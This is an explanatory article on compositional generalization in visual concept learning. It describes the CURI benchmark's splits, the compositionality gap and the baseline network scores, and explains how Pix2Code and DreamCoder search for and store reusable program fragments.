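# Compositional generalization in visual concept learning: neural networks and program-based learners on unseen combinations

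## Concepts, combinations and two ways of learning them

Visual concept learning is a branch of machine learning and cognitive science that studies how a learner can work out a rule, or concept, from example pictures. A concept is true of some scenes and false of others, such as "all objects are cubes" or "there is a red object and everything else is metal". People can learn concepts like these from a handful of examples, even when the concepts combine familiar parts in ways they have not seen before. Researchers have built two broad kinds of machine to do the same. Neural networks adjust a large number of numerical weights until their outputs fit the training examples. Program-based learners write each concept as a small executable expression made up of simpler functions, which they can reuse in later concepts. Supporters of program-based learners expect this reuse to help most with combinations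 that are new to the learner.

### Learning a rule from a few scenes

Suppose someone has a rule in mind and labels scenes by whether they obey it. A scene with a purple metal cube, a purple rubber sphere and a purple rubber cylinder is positive. A scene with a purple metal cube and a yellow rubber sphere is negative, and so is one with three green cubes. The learner then has to say which of several unlabelled scenes obey the rule. The labelled scenes form the support set and the unlabelled ones the query set. Researchers call this few-shot concept learning because the support set is small. *CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that tests learners on combinations withheld from training, supplies 5 positive and 20 negative examples for each concept.

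The intended rule here is "all objects are purple", but the first scene alone also fits many others. These include "there are three objects", which the green cubes rule out, and "no two objects have the same shape", which the yellow sphere rules out. "At least two objects are purple" is consistent with all three scenes, and only a further example, such as two purple objects beside a blue one, can separate it from the intended rule. Vedantam and colleagues deliberately built this kind of ambiguity into their benchmark. On their account, an ideal learner weighs the predictions of every rule that still fits instead of relying on one.

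### New combinations, longer combinations and new parts

Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that the learner encountered separately in training. For example, a learner might train on "all objects are red", "all objects are metal" and "all objects are blue and metal", and then be tested on "all objects are red and metal". Researchers test for this ability with a held-out split, which keeps chosen combinations out of the training data and uses them for testing. They compare the results with those from a random split, which divides the same data by chance.

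Compositional generalization has two forms: systematicity, the ability to handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, and productivity, the ability to handle combinations longer than any in training. In the examples given by *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024), a systematic learner that knows "red" and "car" can handle "red car", and a productive learner that has seen "A and B" can handle "A and B and C". Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A learner could handle every pair of properties and still fail on "all objects are red and metal, or there are exactly two cubes", where one connective is nested inside another.

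Systematicity also comes in degrees. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) use a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994 for language learners. At the weak end, the learner handles new combinations of known words, with each word in a grammatical position where it has appeared before. At the strong end, the learner handles a known word in a position where it has never appeared. Vegner and colleagues warn that the scale is hard to apply directly to vision, because there is no settled theory of the syntax of images. This is less of a problem for the concepts discussed here, because their rules have a grammar even if the images do not. For example, if "red" has only appeared in "all objects are red", then "exactly two objects are red" puts it in a new position.

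Testing a learner on wholly new parts is different from testing it on new combinations of familiar ones. Vedantam and colleagues include a test in which the training concepts mention, for instance, only red, blue and green, and the test concepts depend on yellow. Recombining the old concepts cannot produce "yellow", so the learner needs something like a colour variable that can take any value. The test is easier for a program-based learner whose starting vocabulary already includes yellow. Another kind of test keeps the rule the same and only increases the number of objects in the scene.

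### The origin of the dispute, and the ground between the two sides

The argument over networks and recombination goes back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book could easily have such gaps, because they could learn any entry without the rest. Real speakers do not have them, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that recur from one to the next. They extended the point to animals and to sight, arguing that a creature that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can surely learn to choose the reverse. The neural networks of the day, which they called connectionist, were not designed to have recurring parts, so nothing in their design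 ruled out the gaps. They allowed that a network might implement a symbol system. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the argument as a dilemma for networks, which either fail to behave compositionally or succeed only by implementing the rival theory. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, add that the original challenge was to explain why minds never have the gaps. Benchmarks measure behaviour, so a high score bears on that question only indirectly.

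The remark about implementation suggests that networks and programs are two ends of a range. The baseline that Vedantam and colleagues tested, a prototypical network, is close to the network end. It turns each scene into a list of numbers, averages the lists separately for the positive and negative examples, and gives a query scene the label of the nearer average. The network represents a concept as these two averages, and no part of it stands for "purple" or "all" unless training happens to produce one.

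Near the other end is the system that Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Pix2Code*, describe. Its basic functions and constants, such as "forall" and "count", are its primitives, and the primitives together with the rules for combining them make up its domain-specific language, or DSL. The concept "all objects are purple" comes out roughly as

`forall z in scene: colour(z) = purple`

The system gets this expression from a general function that takes a property and a value and checks whether every object has that value for that property. Colour and purple give the concept above, while colour and grey give "all objects are grey". The system keeps the general function in its library, which stores primitives and reusable solutions.

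Even Pix2Code is partly neural. One network converts the image into a list of objects and properties, and another proposes which functions to try. Neural module networks are nearer the middle of the range. They assemble a new network for each question from smaller trained ones, perhaps one that finds purple things and one that counts. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) combines programs with large pretrained networks. An ordinary network can also move along the range during training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that when the training images covered more combinations, networks with no built-in parts came to represent properties such as colour and shape as separate contributions.

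### What reuse saves

A learner that stores individual values and reuses them has less to learn than one that stores every combination. Many of the computer-generated scenes in this research contain objects in eight colours and three shapes, which give 8 × 3 = 24 pairs from only 8 + 3 = 11 values. Adding two sizes and two materials gives 96 combinations from 15 values. In general, *c* properties with *n* values each give *nᶜ* combinations from *c* × *n* values.

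The number of possible rules grows even faster. There are 72 ways to pick two of those 15 values from different properties. Each pair can be joined with "and" or "or", and the result can apply to "all objects" or "at least one object", so 19 parts produce 72 × 2 × 2 = 288 rules.

The saving disappears in very small worlds. Two colours and two shapes, for example, are four values and make only four pairs. Goodale and Mascarenhas similarly note that a plain list is probably the most efficient implementation of a toy language with only four sentences.

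A smaller stock of parts should also mean fewer training examples. Vegner and colleagues put it this way: if the grammar allows every permutation, a systematic learner's need for data should grow linearly with the number of concepts, and an unsystematic learner's exponentially. Uselis and colleagues proved a sharper result for one idealised case, in which the network's internal code for a red square is simply a code for red plus a code for square. They call such codes linearly factored. Under that assumption the code for an unseen blue circle follows from three seen objects:

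blue circle = blue square − red square + red circle

Red and square cancel, leaving blue and circle. Uselis and colleagues showed that two observed combinations per value are then enough for perfect generalization to all the rest. With eight colours and eight shapes, a model trained on 16 combinations can handle the other 48 without training on them. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) reports a related result for modular networks. On modular tasks of a particular form, the number of examples these networks need does not depend on the number of dimensions in the task, whereas for ordinary networks it grows exponentially with that number.

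These results show what a learner gains once it has the right parts, but not that it will acquire them. A real network also need not behave like a table of 24 separate entries. Wüst and colleagues suggest that their neural baseline scored lower because it "must learn an individual concept representation for each novel composition", but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

### Three conditions

Having fewer parts than combinations to learn leads to correct answers on new combinations only if three conditions hold. The learner must recognise each part whatever it is combined with, the parts must work together in any permitted arrangement, and the learner must be able to find the right arrangement from the examples.

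Recognition is difficult because the same property can look different on different objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that a word makes about the same contribution to every expression it occurs in, as "brown" does in "brown cow", with exceptions for idioms such as "kicked the bucket". In vision, this would mean recognizing purple on any object. But purple rubber is matt and purple metal reflects its surroundings, so a detector trained only on the rubber may have learned "purple and matt". The problem persists in large photograph collections. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", rarely or never appear in LAION-400M, a huge set of captioned images. Researchers can take recognition out of the test by replacing the image with schema input, an accurate symbolic list of the objects and their properties. If a learner fails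 on images but succeeds on schemas, the fault probably lies in its perception.

It is easy to make parts work together in a programming language, where "forall" accepts any function that returns true or false. Training a network doesn't guarantee this, and the results can be uneven, as an example from outside vision shows. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a network trained on many small artificial languages had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. In these languages some nonsense words name coloured discs, and others transform the discs around them, for instance by repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on 100 random strings from the grammar that Lake and Baroni had used for their evaluation. It got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. In one case it could interpret a string with the same colour word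 in all three colour positions, even though the examples had shown that word only on its own. It often failed when the first position instead held a colour word that the examples had shown in combination.

Dividing a network into modules does not always make it generalize compositionally. Vegner and colleagues note that a single unsystematic module can spoil a system's output even when the other modules are sound. Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024), in *What makes Models Compositional?*, cite earlier work by Jarvis and colleagues in which modular functions failed when their modules did not match the divisions in the problem.

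The learner must still search for the right arrangement of primitives, which the counting argument does not cover. Even 30 primitives in six positions allow 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences, though the rules of the language exclude most of them. Pix2Code searches under a time limit and sometimes finds no program, in which case Wüst and colleagues give it a score of 50%, the score expected from guessing. It may also find a program that fits the support set but is still wrong, as "at least two objects are purple" would be in the example above.

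*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) shows how much performance on new compositions can depend on the search method. It describes a neural system that learns its own programming language. Without any search, the system scored 100% on the kinds of compositions it had trained on and 17% on new ones. A simple search raised the score on new compositions to 23%, and a search that used the gradient of the error to improve a candidate program step by step raised it to 91%.

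## CURI: a benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts

CURI (Compositional Reasoning Under Uncertainty) tests new combinations with examples that leave the rule uncertain. Earlier benchmarks of composition lacked this uncertainty. CLEVR, for instance, gives the learner written questions to answer about computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, whereas CURI requires the learner to infer the rule from the examples before applying it. Vedantam and colleagues released a first version in 2020 and published the final one at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. The scores below come from the 2021 version.

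### A grammar for rules about scenes

Every concept in CURI is an expression in a small formal language. Its constants are eight colours, three shapes, two materials, two sizes, the numbers 1 to 3, and eight positions along each of the image's two axes. Functions such as "colour" look up a property of an object, and the signs = and > compare values. "And", "or" and "not" join or reverse conditions, "count" gives the number of objects that meet a condition, and the quantifiers "for-all" and "exists" fix whether every object must meet it or only one. There are three variables: x for a single object, S for all the objects in the scene, and S−x for all of them except x. In this language, "there is a red object and everything else is metal" becomes

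`exists x in S: colour(x) = red and all(material(S−x) = metal)`

Vedantam and colleagues drew two million expressions at random from the grammar, nested at most six levels deep, and ran them on the symbolic descriptions of 990,000 scenes with two to five objects each. They kept an expression only if it was true of at least ten scenes and of no more than 10% of them. The upper limit excludes even the rule "at least one object is red", because with eight equally common colours, a scene of just two objects has a 23% chance of containing a red one. After this and a few other checks, such as a ban on comparing an object's colour with itself, 14,929 expressions remained. Some of them express the same rule in different ways. In the largest such group, about 80 expressions gave the same answer on every scene.

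Shorter rules appear more often in the benchmark, consistent with evidence that people find them easier to learn. A rule written with *l* symbols has a weight proportional to exp(−0.2 × *l*). Adding a second condition takes about five symbols, which cuts the weight to about 37% of what it was.

### How an episode comes about

An episode is one support set and one query set for the same concept. The program that builds it picks a target concept by weight and draws five random scenes that satisfy it. It then looks for other concepts that fit all five scenes, and uses 20 scenes that satisfy one of these concepts but not the target as negatives. Vedantam and colleagues call these hard negatives. If there are too few, the program adds random scenes to reach 20 and relabels any that satisfy the target as positive. It repeats the procedure for the query set. An easier version of the benchmark chooses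 all 20 negatives at random. Each split has 500,000 training episodes and 20,000 test episodes.

In one episode printed in the 2020 version by Vedantam and colleagues, the target is "all objects are spheres and lie left of column 8", where column 8 is the rightmost eighth of the image. The rivals include "every object is a sphere or green" and "every object is a sphere or purple". A scene with a sphere and a green cube satisfies the first rival but not the target, so it can serve as a hard negative. Negatives like this rule out many mistakes about shape, but they rarely test the condition about position.

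That leaves room for ambiguity. In a similar episode, the target is "all objects are purple and lie left of column 8", but several other rules also fit all the labelled examples. Vedantam and colleagues give each one's log probability. These convert to about 99.5% for "all objects are purple", totalled over three ways of writing the rule, and about 0.04% for "all objects are purple and at least one is metal", totalled over two.

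The target and "all objects are purple" disagree only about all-purple scenes with an object in the rightmost column. Few scenes are entirely purple, and objects cluster towards the middle of the image, so 25 examples can easily include no scene that separates the two rules. The target is also longer and starts with less weight. Even a learner that reasoned perfectly would then have good reason to prefer "all objects are purple", and could mislabel a query scene and get less than a perfect score on CURI.

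### What each split withholds

Vedantam and colleagues divide the 14,929 concepts between training and testing in nine ways. Two are for comparison. "Instance IID" uses the same concepts for training and testing, with new episodes, and "Concept IID" splits the concepts at random but keeps all ways of writing the same rule on the same side.

| Split | What only the test concepts contain |
|---|---|
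| Instance IID (same concepts) | nothing new |
| Concept IID (random split) | concepts chosen by chance |
| Counting | chosen pairs of a colour and a number |
| Extrinsic | chosen pairs of a colour and a position, such as grey with 7, red with 1, cyan with 8 and yellow with 5 |
| Intrinsic | green with metal, green with rubber, red with metal, purple with rubber, cyan with rubber |
| Boolean | green with "and", green with "or", red with "or", purple with "and", cyan with "and" |
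| Complexity | expressions longer than ten symbols |
| Binding (colour) | purple, cyan, yellow |
| Binding (shape) | cylinder |

The splits divide the rules but not the pictures. In the intrinsic split, a learner can see green metal objects throughout training, for example in scenes labelled for "all objects are metal", but it never trains on a rule that mentions both green and metal. CURI therefore tests whether the learner can use the two conditions together, and hardly tests whether it can recognise green on an unfamiliar material.

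A keyword search assigns each concept to training or test. In the Boolean split, any rule that contains both "green" and "or" becomes a test concept, even if the "or" joins two other conditions. The lists also withhold more combinations for some colours than for others. In the intrinsic split, no training rule combines green with a named material. Red is withheld only with metal, so the learner can still find out from "red and rubber" how red combines with a material. (The 2021 paper gives red and rubber as its example of a withheld pair, but the list in its appendix withholds red with metal.) Green is similarly restricted in the Boolean split, where no training rule that mentions it contains "and" or "or". The score for a split therefore averages over test concepts that differ in how far they depart from the training rules.

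The appendix doesn't list the combinations withheld in the counting split. Vedantam and colleagues illustrate this split with "exactly 3 squares", but the code release, Facebook Research's *Productive Concept Learning with the CURI Dataset* (2021), labels it "Color Count", so the withheld combinations are pairs like "three" and "red". The complexity split, which tests productivity, roughly separates rules with one or two conditions from longer ones, since "all objects are green and metal" is about ten symbols long in the grammar.

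The two binding splits test new parts, because they withhold individual property values from the training rules. In the colour version, purple, cyan and yellow objects appear in the training scenes, but no training rule names those colours. The learner would have to discover that purple is a colour value like the others, perhaps from rules such as "all objects have the same colour", which name no specific colour. A low score on these splits could come from failing to discover this, so it is poor evidence about how well the learner recombines known concepts.

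### The compositionality gap

A test concept can be new in form but fit nearly the same scenes as a training concept, so a learner could do well on it by applying the old rule. To measure how well a learner can do with the training concepts alone, Vedantam and colleagues compare two idealised learners, which they call oracles. Each oracle has a list of concepts, with the exact scenes that each concept fits, and weighs all the concepts that agree with the support set. The strong oracle's list contains both the training and test concepts, while the weak oracle's contains only the training concepts.

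For a query scene *u* and a support set *D*, each oracle predicts the label *y* by summing over the concepts *h* on its list:

p(y | u, D) = Σₕ p(y | h, u) × p(h | D)

Here p(h | D) is proportional to the concept's prior weight multiplied by the probability of the support labels if *h* were the rule. A concept that contradicts a support label drops out. If M is a score on the test concepts, such as accuracy, then

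compositionality gap = M(strong oracle) − M(weak oracle)

No neural network enters into the calculation, so the gap describes the test and not any particular model.

Suppose a toy split withholds the combination of green and metal and has only three training concepts: "all objects are green", "all objects are metal" and "all objects are small metal cubes". The test concept is "all objects are green and metal". The support set has one positive scene of small green metal cubes and two negative scenes, one of small green rubber cubes and one of large blue metal spheres. The rubber cubes rule out "all objects are green", and the blue spheres rule out "all objects are metal".

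The weak oracle has only "all objects are small metal cubes" left, so it assigns that rule all the probability. The strong oracle also has the correct rule, which is about five symbols shorter and so gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The rule about small metal cubes gets the remaining 27%. Their predictions for four query scenes are as follows.

| Query scene | Correct label | Weak oracle | Strong oracle, with its probability of "positive" |
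|---|---|---|---|
| Small green metal cubes | positive | positive | positive (100%) |
| Large green metal spheres | positive | negative | positive (73%) |
| Small blue metal cubes | negative | positive | negative (27%) |
| Large red rubber spheres | negative | negative | negative (0%) |

The strong oracle scores 100% and the weak oracle 50%, which makes a gap of 50 points.

Vedantam and colleagues calculate the gap with two scores. The first is class-balanced accuracy on the query set. The second is mean average precision, for which the learner ranks 44,787 scenes, three for each concept in the benchmark, from most to least likely to be positive. Precision at a given point in the ranking is the share of scenes up to that point that are actually positive. The score averages precision over many such points and then over all test episodes.

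Mean average precision is a much stricter score than class-balanced accuracy because positives are rare. If a concept fits 1% of the 44,787 scenes, and a learner correctly classifies about 90% of both the positives and the negatives, its class-balanced accuracy is about 90%. But it accepts about 4,430 wrong scenes along with about 400 right ones, so its precision at that threshold is only 8%.

Vedantam and colleagues found the largest gap on the colour binding split, at 34.0 points in accuracy and 86.5 in mean average precision. Shape binding came next, followed by the intrinsic, complexity, Boolean, random and extrinsic splits. Counting had the smallest gap, at 14.2 and 34.4 points, apart from the case where the training and test concepts are the same and the gap is zero by definition. By this measure, the extrinsic and counting splits are less demanding than dividing the concepts at random.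 Withholding a chosen combination doesn't make a test hard if the remaining concepts include good substitutes.

The gap also depends on the negative examples. Replacing hard negatives with random ones reduced the gap by an average of 5.5 points in mean average precision, even with the same concepts withheld. The correct rule and the rule substituted for it seldom classify a random negative differently.

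### The networks and their scores

The baselines that Vedantam and colleagues trained are all prototypical networks. If f(u) is the list of 256 numbers that the network *f* produces for a scene *u*, and c₊ and c₋ are the positive and negative averages, then

p(positive) = exp(−‖f(u) − c₊‖²) / [exp(−‖f(u) − c₊‖²) + exp(−‖f(u) − c₋‖²)]

so the probability rises as the scene's list gets closer to the positive average. Training adjusts *f* until the averages from the support sets predict the labels in the query sets.

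The baselines differ in their input, which is an image, a schema or a sound. In the sound version, each object is a note. The object's colour determines the instrument (a trumpet for grey, a violin for blue), its horizontal position determines when the note plays, and its vertical position determines the pitch. The baselines also differ in how they merge the codes for objects into a code for the scene. The simplest methods average the codes or join them end to end. A relation network compares the objects in pairs, and a transformer repeatedly updates each object's code using the codes of the others. On images and sounds, these methods work with regions of the input because the network has no list of objects.

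The relation network with schema input had the highest mean average precision (mAP) across the nine splits, averaging 49.6%. The table lists the relation network's percentage scores with hard negatives, ordered from the largest compositionality gap to the smallest.

| Split | mAP, schema | mAP, image | mAP, sound | Accuracy, schema | Accuracy, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding (colour) | 15.3 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
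| Binding (shape) | 30.4 | 29.1 | 17.5 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Intrinsic | 55.1 | 47.6 | 24.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Complexity | 52.8 | 45.4 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| Boolean | 51.1 | 38.4 | 25.5 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Concept IID (random split) | 60.7 | 58.5 | 21.8 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| Extrinsic | 59.8 | 60.8 | 18.3 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Counting | 57.4 | 40.3 | 13.0 | 82.2 | 77.7 |
| Instance IID (same concepts) | 63.9 | 58.6 | 22.3 | 87.9 | 87.5 |

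These figures come from the results table of the 2021 paper. A few figures in the paper's text are slightly different. For example, the figure for counting from schemas is 56.25 in the text and 57.4 in the table.

In the bottom row, every test concept was also a training concept, yet no baseline exceeded 63.9%. That split does not test composition, and the two oracles are identical on it, but the network still scored well below them. A large part of the network's shortfall on the other splits must therefore have a cause other than composition. Vedantam and colleagues point to its weighing of rival rules, which is worse than an ideal learner's. They also found that the strong oracle was about equally uncertain on all the splits, so ambiguity does not explain the differences between rows.

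On most splits the schema network beat the weak oracle but fell far short of the strong one. Vedantam and colleagues conclude that the networks "capture some notion of compositionality". But the weak oracle is easy to beat, because it can only apply rules from its list. In the toy case above, a network could accept the large green metal spheres because they resemble the positive example in colour and shine, without having anything that corresponds to "green and metal". On colour binding, the network scored 15.3% and barely beat even the weak oracle. Scores run from 0 to 100%, so the 86.5-point gap between the oracles means that the weak one scored at most 13.5% and the strong one at least 86.5%.

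Comparing results with the random split better shows how much withholding particular combinations lowers scores. With schemas, the relation network scored 60.7% on the random split and between 6 and 10 points less on the intrinsic, complexity and Boolean splits. With images, the drop was between 11 and 20 points. The comparison is rough because the test concepts differ from split to split, but it suggests that an accurate list of objects and properties removes much of the drop, though not all of it. The drops in accuracy are far smaller, at most about three points for either input.

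How a model combines objects could matter as much as the input. On the intrinsic split with images, averaging reached a mean average precision of 34.5% and the transformer reached 54.1%, close to the best score with schema input, 57.9%. Vedantam and colleagues suggest that the transformer's repeated updates produce representations in which properties such as colour and material are easier to separate.

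The extrinsic split, which pairs colours with positions, did not lower the image networks' scores. The relation network scored 60.8% there and 58.5% on the random split, and the image transformer had the highest score of any baseline, 62.1%. Vedantam and colleagues attribute this to the image encoder, a convolutional network that applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. A filter that responds to cyan in one column also responds to it in column 8. An ordinary neural network has this kind of reuse from the start, but only for position.

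Counting was the only split on which the networks did worse than the weak oracle. The schema network's 57.4% is higher than its scores on the intrinsic, complexity and Boolean splits, but the weak oracle does unusually well on counting. The oracle's score must be above 57.4% and, given the gap of 34.4 points, at most 65.6%. Rules from training are probably good substitutes for the new ones here. In scenes of at most five objects, for instance, "more than two objects are red" gives nearly the same answers as "exactly three objects are red" without using the number three.

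Even so, the networks did not match the weak oracle, a learner that only reuses old rules, and their scores varied widely with architecture. With images, the transformer scored 32.4% on counting and simple averaging scored 48.5%, although the transformer had done better on the intrinsic split. With easy negatives, the schema relation network reached 67.9%, and Vedantam and colleagues found that the best models beat the weak oracle. The networks seem to have learned enough about number to reject random scenes, but not enough to reject scenes chosen because a rival rule fits them.

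Vedantam and colleagues also trained the networks with the rules themselves. An extra component had to write out the correct expression from the two averages, which rewarded the network for keeping the parts of the rule in its codes. This raised mean average precision by 2.8 points on average, a small part of the gap to the strong oracle. It brought no significant gain on counting, even when they varied the weight of the extra task from 0.01 to 100. Pix2Code, a later program-based learner, also had difficulty with counting, the only one of eight CURI splits on which it scored below the neural baseline that Wüst and colleagues trained for comparison.

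## How Pix2Code learns visual concepts as programs

The image networks on CURI learned to recognise objects and to judge rules in a single training run. Pix2Code separates the two jobs. One network turns each picture into a list of objects and their properties. Pix2Code then searches for a program that is true of the lists from positive examples and false of those from negative examples, and uses it to classify new pictures. Wüst and colleagues took the search, and the way it improves with practice, from *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which used them for tasks such as sorting lists, editing text and drawing figures.

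### From a picture to a list of numbers

The object extractor is a modified version of Pix2Seq, a detection network that writes out what it finds as a sequence of numbers. The original network writes four numbers for a rectangle around each object and a fifth for the object's class. The modified one writes a separate entry for each property, so an object's rectangle appears four times, with a size, a colour, a shape and a material. Pix2Code merges the entries whose rectangles nearly coincide, which leaves eight numbers per object:

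`[x_min, y_min, x_max, y_max, size, colour, shape, material]`

Positions in the list start at 0, so colour is item 5 and shape is item 6. Properties are coded as numbers, with purple as 6, grey as 0 and a sphere as 1. The list for a large purple rubber sphere ends in 1, 6, 1, 0.

Wüst and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained detector on 2,000 labelled images with two to ten objects each. Its average precision was 98.8% when a predicted rectangle had to overlap the true one by at least half, and 96.5% when averaged over this and stricter overlap requirements. It did worse on small objects (91.1%) than on large ones (99.2%).

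The remaining errors matter because the program search assumes the lists are correct. If the extractor misreads one purple cube in a positive scene as blue, the rule "all objects are purple" contradicts that scene, and the search rejects it even though it is correct. Wüst and colleagues suggest future versions could give the programs probabilities instead of fixed values.

### Searching for a rule

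Pix2Code's DSL has 24 functions and constants, plus the whole numbers from 0 to 9. Some handle logic ("and", "or", "not", "forall", "exists"), some compare or add numbers, and others work on lists. For example, "index" picks out one item of a list and "map" applies a function to every item. The DSL has no words for "colour" or "purple", so "all objects are purple" becomes

`forall z in scene: item 5 of z = 6`

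Using plain numbers means the search can waste time on meaningless programs, such as one that compares an object's colour with the left edge of its rectangle, because both are whole numbers. But it also makes every colour available from the start, including the three that CURI's colour binding split withholds from the training rules.

The search builds programs one symbol at a time. The rules of the language limit which symbols can go where. For instance, "forall" needs a test that returns true or false. A neural network called the code model takes the labelled object lists as input and estimates how likely each symbol is to be useful. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) explain in a later paper on DreamCoder that their network runs only once per task. It produces a table with the probability of each symbol, given the function directly above it and the argument it would fill. Looking up probabilities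 in a table is much faster than running a network at every step, so the search can test more programs.

Pix2Code extends only the most promising unfinished programs and runs the finished ones on the support set, where a program must label all 25 scenes correctly. If several do, Pix2Code keeps the most probable one, which is usually short. It therefore uses a single rule, whereas an ideal learner would weigh all the rules that still fit.

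To classify a new image, the extractor lists the objects and Pix2Code runs the program on the list. If the image shows a purple sphere and a red cube, item 5 is 6 for the sphere and 4 for the cube, so "all objects are purple" returns false. The same program works for two objects or ten because "forall" checks each object in the list.

### Training on solved and invented tasks

Wüst and colleagues trained the program part on 100 concepts from each CURI split, using the true object lists. They gave it labelled scenes but never the correct programs. Each round of training has three phases, which DreamCoder's designers named after waking and sleeping.

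In the waking phase, the system searches for programs that solve the training tasks and keeps up to five for each. At first, it is likely to find only short rules, such as "all objects are blue". In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that recur in these solutions and adds the useful ones to its library. Rules that were too long to find in one round may then be short enough to find in the next. Ellis and colleagues note that this requires some tasks that are easy enough to solve from scratch and others that need the same parts in longer programs.

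The third phase, dreaming, trains the code model. A hundred solved tasks are too few to train a neural network, so the system generates more. It assembles a random program from the library, such as "all objects are metal or one object is green", and runs it on object lists to produce the labels. DreamCoder trains its network on an equal mix of generated tasks and tasks it has already solved. As the library grows, the random programs become more complex, and the network is trained on combinations that none of the original training tasks contain.

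For each invented task, DreamCoder searches for the most probable program that solves it and trains the network to predict that program, rather than the random one that generated the task. This discourages the network from proposing several versions of the same program. In a small test with sums, Ellis and colleagues found that the change cut the share of programs containing a pointless "+ 0" from 31.9% to 2.5%. Some duplicates remain because the table of probabilities cannot prevent both "purple and spherical" and "spherical and purple" from appearing.

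Pix2Code trained for 15 rounds, with search limited to 12 minutes and 96 processors. On CURI's random split, the program part took about 8.7 hours to train and the extractor 4.8 hours. The neural baseline took 18 minutes.

### When a fragment is worth storing

The library that Pix2Code built on CURI's random split shows what this process produces. Four of its functions are:

| Function | Definition | Meaning |
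|---|---|---|
| f0(x, y) | forall z in scene: item x of z = y | every object has value y for property x |
| f1(y) | f0(5, y) | every object has colour y |
| f8 | f1(6) | all objects are purple |
| f18 | f1(0) | all objects are grey |

DreamCoder decides what to store by asking whether a new function would shorten its solutions by more than the function itself costs. In slightly simplified form, it gives each possible library the score

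score = Σₜ log P(solution to task t | library) − λ × (total size of stored functions) − (number of functions)

The first term increases when solutions need fewer or more predictable symbols. The other two terms penalise a large library. DreamCoder adds whichever function raises the score most, and stops when no function would raise it further.

A rough count for f0 illustrates this, assuming every symbol in a solution counts as one unit. Without f0, "all objects are purple" takes seven symbols (forall, =, index, 5, z, 6 and scene). With f0 it takes four (f0, 5, 6 and scene), so each use saves three units. The definition of f0 contains six symbols, and Wüst and colleagues set λ to 1.5, so storing it adds 1.5 × 6 + 1 = 10 units. The savings exceed this at the fourth use. Once f1 exists, f8 saves only one unit per use and storing it adds 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4 units, so it needs five uses. The presence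 of f8 suggests that "all objects are purple" was a common part of the training solutions.

The programs for "all objects are purple" and "all objects are spheres" differ in two places. To find f0, DreamCoder first rewrites both as the same general function applied to two numbers, 5 and 6 in one case and 6 and 1 in the other. Ellis and colleagues describe two short list programs, one that doubles every number and one that subtracts 1 from every number, that can be rewritten in about 10¹⁴ ways. In one of these rewritings, both programs use "map", a function that applies an operation to each item. DreamCoder can represent all these rewritings in a graph with a million nodes and search it in minutes.

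*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, a later system that avoids most of this rewriting. Stitch looks for the fragment with roughly the largest product of size and number of uses. For example, 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1) all have the form 3 + a × b. Stitch starts with a partial fragment such as "3 + gap" and fills in the gap. Each addition can only reduce the number of places where the fragment fits, so Stitch can abandon a fragment as soon as its greatest possible saving falls below the best found so far. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and produced libraries of similar quality.

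Both systems judge a function by how well it compresses past solutions, but a function that does this well may not be useful for future tasks. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach with learners that must form abstractions while still uncertain about future tasks. Compression suits CURI because its splits withhold particular combinations but mostly keep the general form of the rules. For example, the form "all objects have value y for property x" is as useful for the test concepts as for the training concepts.

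### How reuse shortens the search

Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the number of symbols in the program and breadth is the number of plausible options for each symbol. Stored functions reduce the depth but increase the breadth, since each is one more option.

In the starting DSL, the program for "all objects are purple and all are spheres" has fifteen symbols, seven for each half and one for "and". With f0, the program is `and(f0(5, 6, scene), f0(6, 1, scene))`, which has nine symbols. With f8 as well, it is `and(f8(scene), f0(6, 1, scene))`, which has seven. The table uses an assumed round figure of ten for the number of symbols from the starting DSL that fit at each point in a program, and adds one for each stored function.

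| Library | Symbols in the program | Options per symbol | Possible programs of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting DSL | 15 | 10 | 10¹⁵ = 1,000 trillion |
| With f0 | 9 | 11 | 11⁹ ≈ 2.4 billion |
| With f0, f1 and f8 | 7 | 13 | 13⁷ ≈ 63 million |

The general function, f0, provides most of the saving, cutting the search by a factor of about 400,000. The functions for colour and purple cut it by a further factor of 38. The code model then reduces the number of options for each symbol. If it left three likely options per symbol, 3⁷ = 2,187 programs would remain, compared with about 14 million (3¹⁵) without the stored functions.

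Reuse can also make a search longer. "Exactly three objects are grey" takes nine symbols, because the program must first collect the colours of all the objects and then count the zeros. None of the functions in the table shortens it. With 13 options per symbol instead of 10, the search could take up to 10.6 times as long. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since f0 and its relatives only fit where the program needs a true-or-false value, and the code model can learn to rank them low. Still, functions for "all objects are..." don't help with counting, which was Pix2Code's weakest CURI split.

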